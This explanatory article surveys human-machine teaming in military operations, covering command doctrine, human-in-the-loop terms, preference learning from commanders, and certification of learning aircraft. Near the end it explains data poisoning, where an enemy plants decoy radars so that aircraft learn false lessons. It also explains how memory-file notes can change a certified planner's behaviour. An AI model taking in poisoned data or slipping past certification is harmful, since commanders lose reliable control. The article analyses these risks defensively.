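# Human-machine teaming in military operations: learning, context and delegated authority

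## Command, control and the human-machine team

Human-machine teaming is the military practice of combining people and AI systems in a team, where each does part of a mission and depends on the others for the rest. The machine may be an uncrewed aircraft, a ground vehicle, or a program that sorts intelligence or drafts plans. In *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming*, a study for the Atlantic Council think tank, Nurkin and Siegel (2023) pointed out that people mostly deal with AI agents as software with no physical form, and they wanted the definition to cover both software and physical machines.

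The Pentagon is now building an organisation around such systems. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the US military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported a target of 1 October 2027 for its initial capability. Armies have long asked how much lieutenants should decide for themselves, and they now face a similar question about machines. Much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from military doctrine, the published principles that guide how a force operates.

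### Command and control

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) defines command and control (C2) as a designated commander's exercise of authority and direction over subordinate forces. In practice, the term also covers the means of sending orders and checking their results.

Command is the lawful authority that an individual holds over subordinates through rank or appointment. A headquarters cannot hold it. Control is keeping forces in line with what the commander wants by giving direction, collecting feedback and moving information to whoever needs it. The Army regards control as more science than art, because much of it depends on things a staff can measure, such as rates of movement, supplies used and the effects of weapons. The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024) defines control slightly differently, as a narrower kind of authority that covers only part of what a unit does.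 A commander may hold it over units that otherwise belong to someone else.

The two doctrines have much the same implications for machines. Software can take over the calculation and reporting that make up a good deal of control, but command is a legal standing that software does not have. The Australian text adds that command depends on actions only human beings can perform, whatever the state of technology.

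Authority, responsibility and accountability have separate meanings in military command, though civilians use the words almost interchangeably. Authority is the right and power to judge, act or command. Responsibility is the expectation that a person will perform a duty to an accepted standard. Accountability means accepting the outcome, and the Australian Defence Force applies it to commanders regardless of what they personally knew or did. After a 2017 raid in Yemen that killed an American serviceman, destroyed an aircraft and caused between four and twelve civilian casualties, the head of US Central Command testified publicly that he was responsible.

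The distinction matters most when a commander delegates. Suppose a company commander lets a sergeant choose a patrol's route. The sergeant now has the authority to choose and answers to the commander for the choice, but the commander still answers to the battalion for the patrol. The U.S. Army states flatly that commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility. Under the looser Australian wording, a commander can hand over responsibility for particular tasks but keeps overall responsibility.

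### Mission command and commander's intent

Mission command is a style of command in which commanders say what to achieve and subordinates decide how. It originated in Prussia after Napoleon's victory at Jena in 1806, as reformers came to accept that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did and would respond faster if they could act on what they saw. The German army wrote the approach, *Auftragstaktik*, into its drill regulations in 1888.

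The opposite of mission command is prescriptive command, in which people at the top of the hierarchy make the decisions and issue detailed orders for others to follow closely. This tends to be slow and works badly when messages stop getting through. The Australian Defence Force nonetheless recommends it for most offensive cyber operations. In 2024 the force stopped treating mission command as its single approach and placed the two styles at the ends of a spectrum, with a stated bias towards mission command.

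Its historical case is the attack on the French village of Hamel in 1918, where Lieutenant General John Monash used both. In planning, he gave up his preference for leading with tanks because his subordinates wanted infantry behind a rolling artillery barrage. Once the fighting began, he insisted on strict adherence to one plan. His troops took the position in 93 minutes.

The commander's intent makes mission command workable. It is a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and desired end state. The purpose is why the operation matters to the wider force. The method covers the main things the force must accomplish, but not how to accomplish them, and the end state is the set of conditions that should hold when the operation ends. If orders no longer fit the situation and subordinates cannot reach headquarters, they can use the intent to work out what would still serve the purpose.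 Under doctrine, commanders should write the statement themselves and keep it to a few paragraphs.

The commander still has to check, so subordinates explain their plans back to the commander. Otherwise, headquarters may direct a battle that differs from the one the troops are fighting. The Australian formula for the whole cycle is "set, follow, check, support and adapt".

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) compares the principles of mission command in NATO and five national forces, alongside a 2020 assessment by Bunker of which principles could apply to a machine. Bunker answered "yes" for competence and risk acceptance, "no" for mutual trust, and "yes and no" for shared understanding, commander's intent, orders and disciplined initiative. The mixed answers leave a great deal open, and all of the answers are expert judgements without test results to support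 them.

The conclusion about trust is the easiest to defend, because a commander can come to trust a machine by watching it perform, but the machine cannot trust the commander in return. Among people, that returned trust matters because subordinates take the initiative when they believe their commander will stand by an honest mistake. Such a promise has no effect on a machine, so whatever encourages or restrains its initiative has to come from its design, its training and the limits people set on it. Hepworth and colleagues nonetheless want command, rather than continuous control, to be the model for directing autonomous systems.

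### Software, vehicles and agents

The most common machine partner is software that makes recommendations. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme cited as an example by Nurkin and Siegel, detects and tags objects or people in imagery so that analysts can choose where to look. Other software offers a commander a course of action (COA), a possible plan for a given problem. In July 2026 the Army declared its Next Generation Command and Control software ready to roll out across the force. According to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), the software replaces separate systems for artillery, supply and airspace with shared data, and runs AI tools at every level from the individual soldier to the corps.

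That announcement concerns readiness and does not measure how the tools affect a commander's decisions. Seven months earlier, an Army article, *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025), described AI's effect on front-line soldiers and commanders as "still taking shape". Hepworth and colleagues observe that even a program that only merges sensor data into one picture, without recommending anything, can influence the decision a commander makes from it.

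Uncrewed vehicles act on the world directly. The best-known design is the "loyal wingman", in which a pilot assigns tasks to a handful of relatively cheap uncrewed aircraft. These fly ahead to scout, jam enemy electronics, strike, or draw fire away from the crewed aircraft. *From Tools to Teammates* (Neads, Galbreath and Farrell, 2021), a paper for the Australian Army, calls robots of this sort "autonomy-in-motion" and software "autonomy-at-rest".

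Language-model agents are the newest addition to human-machine teams. A large language model is an AI system that has learned from huge amounts of text and produces text in reply. It becomes an agent when its builders connect it to tools, such as databases, mapping programs or a messaging system, and let it carry out a series of steps towards a goal. An agent asked for a supply route could look up which bridges are standing, calculate a route, find that the trucks are too heavy for one bridge, recalculate and draft the order. Military planners have experimented with the underlying models since at least 2023. That year, the US Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting used them in war games to connect layers of information, from regional economics down to a single country, and planners used the results to refine their courses of action.

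The contractor Scale AI has gone further and promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan, test and carry out multi-step actions. The company's description of its own product is not evidence of how it performs in the field. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis, found it unclear where such agents would fall in the Pentagon's categories of autonomy. Those categories describe weapon systems, but an agent may work on planning and target selection, before any weapon is used.

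### In, on and out of the loop

Descriptions of how much a person oversees a machine usually refer to the person's place in the "loop", the repeating cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person to approve its next step. With a human on the loop, it goes ahead unless a person intervenes. With a human out of the loop, no person takes part in the decision once the machine is running. Supervision from on the loop is useful only if the supervisor has time to understand what is happening and stop it.

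For weapons, Just Security matches these terms roughly to the Pentagon's own. A semi-autonomous weapon (in the loop) engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon (on the loop) can select and engage targets itself while an operator watches and can halt it. An autonomous weapon needs no further intervention after activation. The match is loose because the two vocabularies developed separately. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the policy's 2023 revision, noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy.

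A machine's place on this scale depends on orders as well as engineering. Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can run a whole mission by itself. Yet in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive said that an operator must make the final call on each target, which puts a human in the loop. The same drone could operate either way with no change to its hardware. Neads and colleagues define autonomy as the ability of a machine to perform a task without human input. For a commander, it is more useful to define autonomy as the range of decisions a machine is permitted to make without a person's approval.

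Permission of this kind applies to particular functions. In *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a committee of the US National Academies reduced the matter to two questions, autonomy from whom and autonomy to do what. Its example is space hardware that puts itself into "safe mode" when it detects certain faults. The hardware has high autonomy to protect itself, but that does not mean it is free to do anything else. The US Department of Defense's 2023 policy directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, likewise refers to autonomous and semi-autonomous functions, which it covers even on armed platforms with a crew aboard.

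The same mixture of human and machine control has appeared in combat. In June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine flew small quadcopters against airfields deep inside Russia. Operators chose the final target groups on their screens, while the drones could correct their own flight after losing the radio link and detonated without a further command. The drones were autonomous in steering and detonation but not in choosing what to attack, so the question of whether they were autonomous has no single answer.

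### Team or tool

A person using a clever machine is not automatically in a team with it. The National Academies committee took its definition from research on human crews, where a team has common goals, assigned roles and interdependence. A soldier's rifle, helmet and map do not meet this definition. Neither do several people who each report separately to a superior and get separate orders, because none of them has to adjust to the others. In military training studies, the best tactical teams communicated clearly, and their members noticed when extra work was needed and began doing it.

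By this standard, a camera drone that flies a fixed track whatever its operator does is a tool, but one that moves to cover the gap when the operator sends another drone elsewhere does part of a team member's job. Neads and colleagues expected autonomous systems to become team members "in a functional sense", a forecast they based on policy documents and interviews with 17 serving officers and one civilian expert.

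The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, whose argument the committee takes up, thinks calling a machine a "teammate" does harm because it leads users to expect more than designers can deliver, leaving them misled or disappointed. He prefers "supertools", "tele-bots" or "active appliances", which make it clear that the machine serves a person's goals and the person stays in control.

Another objection comes from military doctrine, specifically the argument in the Australian text that it is hard to see how responsibility can exist without authority and accountability. A commander can give a machine something that works like authority, but no one can discipline it or put it on trial, and it has no career to lose. When the company commander delegated the route to the sergeant, both of them were accountable for the result. If she had delegated it to a program, the program could not have shared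 that accountability, though calling it a teammate makes this easy to forget.

The committee replied that members of a military team need not be human, since armies have long worked with dogs and other animals. It thought the important things were each member's tasks and the information each one needs. It also said that the word "team" does not imply equal responsibility or authority, and that people should be in charge. Its practical argument was that more capable machines need more coordination with people, and that designers are more likely to provide this coordination if they aim for teamwork. The committee admitted that the AI systems of its day fell substantially short of such teamwork.

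This answers the accountability objection, at least for readers who have the definition in front of them. It answers Shneiderman less well, because a tired operator will not be consulting definitions, and experiments are needed to show whether the word "teammate" leads people to rely too much on a machine. The word is defensible as a description of how people and machines coordinate their work, but it describes their positions in the chain of command poorly.

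The committee also expected a human-machine team to outperform people or AI working alone only if the people could predict the machine's behaviour, trust it appropriately, make good decisions based on its output and control it in time.

### An officer with eight aircraft

In a hypothetical case that combines these elements, a brigade is to cross a river before dawn while enemy rocket launchers move through the hills on the far side. An Army captain directs eight uncrewed aircraft, more than the handful in the loyal-wingman idea. Six carry cameras and radio receivers, and two carry weapons. An AI planner runs in her command post. It is a language-model agent that reads the aircraft's reports, uses a route-planning program and proposes courses of action to her. It can send instructions to the aircraft only after she approves them.

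The brigade commander has given her his intent. The purpose is to get the brigade across without rockets hitting the bridge. The method is to find the launchers early and strike only those that threaten the crossing. The end state is a brigade on the far bank with no working launcher in range. He has added one limit: she needs his approval for any strike near a village on the eastern road. Enemy jamming cuts her radio link to some of the aircraft for minutes at a time.

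The arrangement meets the committee's test of interdependence. The planner's proposals depend on what the scouts find, and the scouts' next search areas depend on which proposal the captain accepts. If she loses an aircraft, the planner must rework the search and the remaining aircraft must cover more ground. At the start of the mission, she and the brigade commander divide the decisions as follows.

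| Function | Who decides | The captain's place |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a safe distance from other aircraft | The aircraft | Out of the loop |
| Flying around a newly detected radar | The aircraft, unless she stops it | On the loop |
| Moving a scout to a different search area | The captain, on the planner's proposal | In the loop |
| Releasing a weapon away from the village | The captain | In the loop |
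| Releasing a weapon near the village | The brigade commander, at the captain's request | In the loop, but unable to approve alone |

The captain may change the flight and search settings while the aircraft are in the air, but the brigade commander controls the weapons settings.

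## How machines learn from soldiers and commanders

The captain at the river can change her aircraft's search settings, but she cannot write a rule in advance for every hill and radar. With machine learning, a program instead adjusts itself to examples or feedback, and some of that feedback can come from her. In *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control*, Madison, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) call methods that let people steer a program in this way "interactive machine learning". Most of the team worked at the US Army's research laboratory.

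A model usually stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine its output for a given input. A language model can also use a lesson written as plain text in its input, without any change to its parameters, which complicates certifying the machine as safe.

### Demonstrations and corrections

In teaching by demonstration, a person does the job while the system records each situation and the person's response. Training then adjusts the model's parameters until it produces similar actions in similar situations. If the captain flew forty searches by hand, an aircraft could learn to keep behind ridges without anyone defining a ridge. It would also learn her habits. Perhaps she always flew around the north side of a certain hill because her launch site was to the north. The recordings would show the turn but not the reason for it, so an aircraft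 launched from the south would also fly around the north side.

Demonstrations also cover too few situations. A skilled operator seldom gets into serious trouble, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from it. If the machine makes a small steering error, the aircraft can end up somewhere the captain never flew. The machine's next choice is then closer to a guess, and the errors compound.

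Developers can make up for some of this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and training favours those that score highly. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) uses for comparison an Army system that started from a single human demonstration and then fought 112,000 simulated battles. Most of what such a system learns comes from the simulator and from whoever set the scoring rules, rather than from the human demonstration.

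A person can teach a machine by correcting it while it works. In *Re-Envisioning Command and Control*, a companion to the paper on interactive learning, McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) imagine a staff officer telling a planning system to "approach from the opposite direction to avoid being seen". In one of their fictional accounts, a sergeant highlights part of a plan and says "fix that". Correction is efficient because the person responds to a mistake the machine has actually made, which a demonstration may never cover.

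When an officer corrects a plan, the system can revise only that plan, or it can also update its parameters so that the correction carries over to later missions. Carrying it over is risky because a remark about the approach to one ridge might apply only to that ridge, to every approach in daylight, or to every approach. Corrections also require someone who is watching and has a working link. If the enemy jams a captain's radio, her aircraft receive no corrections, and a system that treats silence as approval would learn that everything it did during the jamming was right.

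### Ratings and comparisons

Rating a plan takes less effort than demonstrating one. A captain scores the plan out of ten, or marks it good or bad, and training fits a scoring function that predicts her ratings. But she may give the same plan a seven on Monday and a six on Thursday, another officer may use the scale differently, and a single rating for a whole plan doesn't show which part she disliked.

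Comparing two plans side by side avoids the problem of the scale. The usual way to learn from such choices is a formula that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

R(A) is the score the model gives to plan A, and exp R(A) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power R(A). The formula turns two scores into the probability that the person will choose A.

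Suppose the captain's planner offers her two ways to search the hills. Its scoring function subtracts 1 point for every ten minutes a plan takes and 3 points for every expected aircraft loss.

| Plan | Time | Expected losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 30 minutes | 2 aircraft | −3 − 6 = −9 |
| Careful | 50 minutes | 1 aircraft | −5 − 3 = −8 |

The careful plan scores 1 point more. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by exp(−8) leaves 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), which is 1 / 1.368, or 0.73. The planner therefore predicts a 73% chance that she will choose the careful plan, which is separate from the plan's chance of success. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, so −8 and −9 give the same answer as 101 and 100. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

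She picks the fast plan because dawn is close. Training then adjusts the penalties so that the model would have given her choice a higher probability. One small step might raise the penalty for ten minutes from 1 to 1.15 and lower the penalty for an aircraft from 3 to 2.93, which would reduce the predicted chance of her choosing the careful plan from 73% to 65%.

The calculation is correct, but it may have produced the wrong conclusion about the captain's preferences. Because the scoring function has no term for dawn, her choice counts as evidence that she cares more about time and less about aircraft than previously estimated. The revised estimate will still apply next week, when there is no hurry. Many more comparisons under varied conditions would help, but only if the inputs included the time of day. The method also learns only from plans that the planner has proposed. If both were bad,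 the captain's choice still counts as a preference for one of them.

Pooling choices from many people can hide the differences between them. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *Steerable Pluralism* that the standard method for training chatbots on human preferences can reflect those preferences only on average. If half the captains in an army always chose speed and half always chose to protect their aircraft, a model trained on their pooled choices could predict a 50% chance of each choice for every captain.

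### Lessons in writing

A language model reads its context before it replies. The context consists of its instructions, the documents it has been given and the conversation so far. If a commander adds a lesson to the context, such as "do not send two scouts up the same valley", the model may follow it immediately, without any change to its parameters. This is called in-context learning. The lesson is lost when the conversation ends unless the system saves it to a memory file and loads it next time.

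Anyone on the staff can read a file of written lessons and delete a bad entry, which nobody can do with a model's few billion parameters. But the model may fail to apply a lesson, or apply it in the wrong situation. Files also fill up with old notes that contradict newer ones.

Goecks and Waytowich built COA-GPT to plan military operations from written material. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from Army doctrine, a list of permitted commands, the mission, the terrain and the position of every unit, and the model produced plans within seconds. They tested it in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II, where 16 friendly units had to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the other side.

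The commander's feedback followed a script. In the first round, the model was told to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aviation. In the second, it was told to send only the scout to one of the bridges and to split the other ground units into two groups, each heading for the enemy artillery. The researchers generated five plans for each version of the system and simulated each plan ten times.

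Working from text alone, COA-GPT scored higher on average than the systems trained by reinforcement learning, even before any feedback. Feedback raised its scores and made them more consistent. The best version scored 3.4% below a human expert who had played the mission 15 times. However, COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because each of its units followed a single opening order for the whole battle, while the expert and the other systems could give new orders throughout.

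This is good evidence that a language model can turn a sentence from a commander into revised orders, but weak evidence that it can learn from a commander, because the feedback was the same whatever the plan and already contained the better tactics. The task was also easy, mostly because the enemy stayed in fixed positions at the crossings.

Later systems check their plans before anyone sees them. In *IFPV* (2026), several language-model agents develop a plan from the commander's intent, and a simulated opponent then attacks it. In simulation, this increased mission success by 19.4% and cut the average cost of an operation by 41.7% compared with planning in a single step. The quality of the feedback depends on how closely the simulated opponent resembles the real one.

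*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) measures how much 2026 models get out of written material. Most of the team works at Scale AI, the contractor that promotes agentic warfare. They gave twenty models packets of ten to twelve documents about invented crises and asked for a mission analysis, in which a staff works out what the problem is before proposing any plan. Experts had written 1,257 items for grading the results, and the best model got 62% of them right.

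Across the models, the pass rate was 58% for points that one document stated outright and 33% for judgments that the model had to infer. Six in ten failures were plain omissions. An officer writing lessons into a planner's memory would do better to spell out the consequence as well as the fact, since a model told that a bridge is down may not mention that the fuel trucks now need another route. Written guidance also has to work with whatever the provider has built into the model. A content filter cut off every brief that Claude Fable 5.1 produced in one scenario and four out of five in another.

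The benchmark includes no briefs written by human staffs, so we can't tell from it whether a tired human staff would do better than 62%. By contrast, the US Air Force's DASH trials give people and AI tools the same planning problems. Even the credentialed planners who graded a sample of the benchmark's briefs agreed with one another only moderately, which is a problem for any method that treats an expert's judgment as the right answer.

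### From one teacher to a headquarters

So far the machine has learned from one person, but a headquarters has dozens of people who could teach it, of different ranks and specialities, and they move to new posts every few years. Madison and colleagues proposed a research programme called scalable interactive machine learning to deal with this. One strand covers algorithms that let people shape plans in a changing situation, another covers the roles and trust within human-AI teams, and a third covers making both work across many kinds of operation.

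Researchers found that most existing methods learn from a single person or treat feedback from several people as if it all came from one. Some methods distinguish between teachers, but they often need all the feedback in advance or an answer from every person to every question. Neither is realistic when staff officers may be asleep or out of radio contact. The researchers suggest giving more weight to people with more expertise. But this makes it difficult to pass on critical information that only a minority has, a problem they list as unsolved. For example, if a junior analyst has seen that a bridge is down, her report should outweigh the views of ten confident colonels who have not seen it.

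Differences in rank pose a separate problem. Research on learning in hierarchies has mostly considered only two levels, with people giving feedback at only one of them. In the river crossing, the brigade commander forbids strikes near the village without his approval, while the captain's choices show that she likes to move fast. A system that treated both as preferences would, after enough of her choices, start to sacrifice his limit for speed. His limit must therefore be a constraint that feedback from lower ranks cannot weaken. McDowell and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of input. The staff in their imagined scenario can forbid an action outright, for example by setting a minimum height for aircraft above mountains, and can separately raise or lower the importance of an objective such as the safety of their troops.

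They also hope such a system would keep a unit's expertise when its people leave. A new commander would inherit a planner adapted to her predecessor, which may both help and hinder her. The two papers are research agendas illustrated with fiction, and COA-GPT was the working example that accompanied them.

### Matching a decision-maker's priorities

When experts disagree, one response is to fit the machine to a particular person instead of averaging the experts' judgements. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, set up the In the Moment programme in 2022 to try this. According to DARPA's *In the Moment*, the programme's question is whether people are more willing to delegate high-stakes decisions to an AI system that matches their own way of deciding. The first setting was battlefield triage, where a medic must choose whom to treat first and often no answer is clearly correct.

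In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) wrote 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, such as risk aversion and fairness. Each answer to a scenario represented a high or low level of an attribute. They described the desired level in the model's instructions and checked whether the model chose the matching answer. To make the results more consistent, they ran each question five times with that instruction and five times with the opposite one, and counted each answer given under the opposite instruction as a vote against that answer.

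With no instruction, Llama 2 13B gave the low-level answer 51% of the time. The instruction raised this to 76%, and the voting raised it to 86%. A smaller model, Falcon 7B, improved little or got worse. All of these models are now very old, and one attribute had only three scenarios.

Adams and colleagues, at the same contractor, Kitware, later developed a method in which a formula, rather than the language model, chooses the option. The model reads five worked examples and scores every option on each attribute from 0 to 1. The formula then picks the option closest to the person's profile. For example, a medic's profile might be 0.2 for considering who was to blame and 0.8 for going to look for more casualties. An option that scores 0.3 and 0.7 is 0.14 away from that profile, and one that scores 0.9 and 0.5 is 0.76 away, so the formula picks the first. A supervisor who dislikes the result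 can see which score caused it.

The main results on people come from McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. They measured four attributes in 64 US military medical staff, mostly combat medics, and showed them decisions by AI systems that matched their priorities closely, matched them poorly, or were not designed to match them. Participants trusted the closer matches more, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so the closeness of the match accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust.

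The other finding looks much stronger. When participants had to choose between two AI systems, they picked the one fitted to them 85% of the time. But they could not choose to keep the decision themselves, so the figure does not measure how many medics would have preferred that.

In October 2025 the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran its own version with military medics, first at a desk and then in virtual reality. According to Dstl's March 2026 account, *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, participants learned only afterwards that the "medic" whose decisions they were judging was an AI system. The account gives no results. The American programme has moved on to cybersecurity, where a defender may have to choose between keeping a network running and keeping its data secret. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, this second phase began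 in April 2025 and aims to raise the preference for delegating to fitted systems from 60% to 85%.

Newer models still do not match their users' priorities automatically. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) examined 1,248 variants of emergency triage cases and found that the default balance between missing a serious case and raising a false alarm varied widely between models, in ways that clinicians could not easily anticipate. When told what balance to strike, the Claude models all moved in the right direction but generally not far enough. A commander who tells a machine how cautious to be should therefore check whether its behavior has changed as much as intended.

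Matching a machine's priorities to a person's makes sense where the law leaves room for judgment, and someone has to define where that is before the matching starts. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief has worse injuries than the person who tried to stop him. The unadjusted model treats the thief first, but the model set to reward moral merit treats the other patient first. A military medic who treated a less badly hurt comrade before a wounded prisoner because of moral merit would breach the First Geneva Convention, which allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order of treatment.

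### Learning to fly in combat

For its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, DARPA had teams train AI agents in simulators for dogfights, which leave no time to discuss options, and then put the agents in a modified F-16 called the X-62A VISTA. The teams went from simulation to the first flights in December 2022 in less than three years, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

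By September 2023 the X-62A was flying mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the tests took place, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. A human pilot sat in the X-62A's cockpit in case of trouble.

Officials would not tell reporters how often the AI agent won its dogfights. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) quotes the programme manager as saying that the purpose was to show that such agents can be tested safely. The public record supports that modest claim but does not show how skilled the agents are.

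An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said that the team could fly an agent, update it with data from the flight and fly it again within hours. A safety trip system on the aircraft made this possible. Engineers chose and loaded the changes, sometimes while the jet was in the air, so these fast updates are not evidence that an agent can safely retrain itself in combat.

In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that an agent trained in simulation had flown missile-evasion manoeuvres on the X-62A (Army Recognition, *U.S. Air Force's X-62A aircraft hosts Lockheed Martin's tactical AI*). In a larger step, DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent had flown an ordinary F-16 fitted with a conversion kit. The pilot took off, handed over control and took it back for the landing. Several F-16s now have the kit, and DARPA will use them in Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements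 (AIR), the successor to ACE.

AIR deals with fights between several aircraft too far apart for pilots to see each other, so they depend on sensors. DARPA's *AIR* lists two aims that ACE's close-range duels mostly left aside: models that improve automatically as data comes in, and agents that can cope with deception and with an enemy they know little about. Expert pilots are to give feedback along the way.

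### Updating a machine that has passed its tests

Certification means that an authority has examined a particular version of a machine and approved it for particular uses. In April 2024 Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the Air Force Test Pilot School, said that no pathway existed for certifying an aircraft controlled by machine learning (Breaking Defense, *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*, 2024). The July 2026 flights still had a pilot aboard to monitor the agent.

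An aircraft that keeps learning is even harder to certify, because every update to its parameters produces a slightly different machine from the one that was tested. A change that improves its search for launchers in forest might make the search worse in open country, and nobody would find out until the aircraft flew there.

Freezing the model keeps the test results valid, but it also prevents the model from adapting to concept drift, a change in the relationship between the inputs and the right answer. Suppose the captain's aircraft learned in the spring that a certain radar signal usually indicates a nearby rocket launcher, but by summer the enemy has begun placing the same radars in empty fields. The sensors still detect the signal as well as before, but it no longer reliably indicates a launcher, and a frozen model will keep sending scouts to the fields.

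Changed conditions can also cause a model to fail when the meaning of objects stays the same. A launcher under snow or a new camouflage net is still a launcher, but it may not resemble anything in the training images. Retraining is the remedy in both cases. The UK government's *AI-powered drones to detect explosive threats and protect military personnel* reports a trial in which engineers quickly retrained models to recognise new kinds of mine and work in different surroundings.

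The sensible compromise is to collect feedback in the field, retrain the model elsewhere, test it on both old and new cases, and release it as a numbered version that units can roll back. This delays updates, so if the enemy changes its decoys every week and testing takes a month, the certified version is always out of date.

Designers can shorten the tests by limiting what the learned part can do. The X-62A's safety trip system does this, and the conversion kit for the ordinary F-16s leaves the jet's core software alone and lets the pilot disengage the AI with a switch. Fixed limits work for quantities that an instrument can measure, such as height, speed or the distance to another aircraft, but they cannot detect that an agent is flying safely to the wrong valley. A simple trip system helps least with the parts of the captain's system that plan and search, which would benefit most from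 learning in the field.

With language models, people can bypass certification unintentionally. An authority could test the captain's planner, freeze every parameter and approve it, but if the planner also keeps a memory file, its behaviour can change the next time someone adds a note. To certify such a system properly, the authority would need to control the file as well, or at least test how much the notes can change the system's behaviour.

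These methods all need data to learn from, but real combat data is scarce, and most armies have never fought the war they are preparing for. To get usable images, Dstl had staff drive military vehicles into realistic battlefield positions among other traffic, with camouflage and obscurants, while companies recorded them on visual and infrared cameras. Staged recordings are a reasonable substitute for real data on what a vehicle looks like, but a poorer one for data on how an enemy commander makes decisions.

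Combat also provides incomplete feedback. When the captain chooses the fast plan, nobody finds out how the careful one would have gone. If the brigade crosses safely, the planner will log a success whether the launchers were destroyed or were never there.

Finally, the enemy can supply some of the data. If the aircraft learn from experience which valleys to avoid, an enemy can teach them to avoid a valley it wants to use by placing cheap radar transmitters there. Engineers call this data poisoning. Unlike an ordinary decoy, it still affects the aircraft after the transmitters are gone. Retraining to correct drift makes poisoning easier, because an enemy can plant less data when a system accepts new data more readily.

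Madison and colleagues suggest assigning some staff to check incoming data for deception before the system uses it. Units can also record where each lesson came from, so that they can remove everything learned from a source that turns out to be false. Removing lessons from a memory file means deleting some lines, but removing them from trained parameters usually means going back to an earlier version and training again without the bad data, which is hard to do during an operation.

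## How people learn when to rely on the machine

The captain also has to learn about the aircraft while they learn from her. When a scout reports a rocket launcher in the hills, she must decide whether to act on the report or examine the image herself. Her choice depends on her mental model of the machine, her working idea of how it behaves and where it goes wrong. The National Academies committee used the term for the knowledge that lets crew members anticipate what a colleague will do or need. A captain with a good mental model of her scouts' software might expect it to find launchers parked in the open but confuse them with fuel trucks at dusk.

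### Forming a mental model

In training, the captain gets her first idea of when to rely on the software. Instructors tell her what it does and let her use it in exercises, so what she learns depends on the cases they choose. If every exercise takes place in the sort of terrain shown in most of the software's training images, she sees it at its best and can't tell how it behaves elsewhere.

Explanations can fill some of the gap. The software might highlight the part of an image that most affected its label. She has reason to accept the label if that part is the launch tube on the back of the vehicle, and reason to look again if it is a shadow. A language model can produce a written explanation, but it generates this the same way as any other text, and the explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* points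 out that a fluent explanation can make advice seem more credible even when the reasoning behind it is weak.

Many systems also display a confidence figure. When a system labels vehicles as launchers with 90% confidence, the figure is useful if nine out of ten of them are launchers. Engineers can check this on test images, but the result holds only for images like the ones they tested. A model that has never been trained or tested on images of snow-covered launchers can label one a truck and still display 95%.

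The captain would learn most if she always found out whether the machine was right, but in combat she gets the same incomplete feedback as her planner. If she rejects a report of a launcher, perhaps nobody visits the spot and she never learns whether the report was correct.

An operator learns especially slowly about rare failures. If the software is wrong in 3% of cases, there is a 54% chance (0.97^20) that she will see no mistakes in her first 20 cases. After 100 cases she can expect to have seen three, which is too few to show a pattern. Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on the Patriot air defence system in the late 1970s, warns in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that a long run of successful operation also makes operators complacent, so that they stop making sensible checks.

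### What good calibration is worth

Over-reliance means following a machine more than its reliability in the situation justifies. Under-reliance means rejecting its output when using it would have been better. Much over-reliance comes from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, or to miss something because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people prefer their own judgement even when they have evidence that the algorithm does better.

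Trust calibration is the match between a person's reliance on a machine and the machine's reliability in a given situation. A machine's average accuracy can hide large differences between situations. Suppose an AI system is right 97% of the time in familiar cases, which make up 80% of the total, and 55% of the time in unfamiliar ones. An officer working alone is right 80% of the time in both kinds of case.

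| Policy | Familiar cases | Unfamiliar cases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 97% | 55% | 88.6% |
| Never follow the AI | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Follow the AI only in familiar cases | 97% | 80% | 93.6% |

The overall figures weight the two kinds of case by how common they are. For the last policy, the overall figure is 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.936. The officer beats the AI by five percentage points even though she is much less accurate on average.

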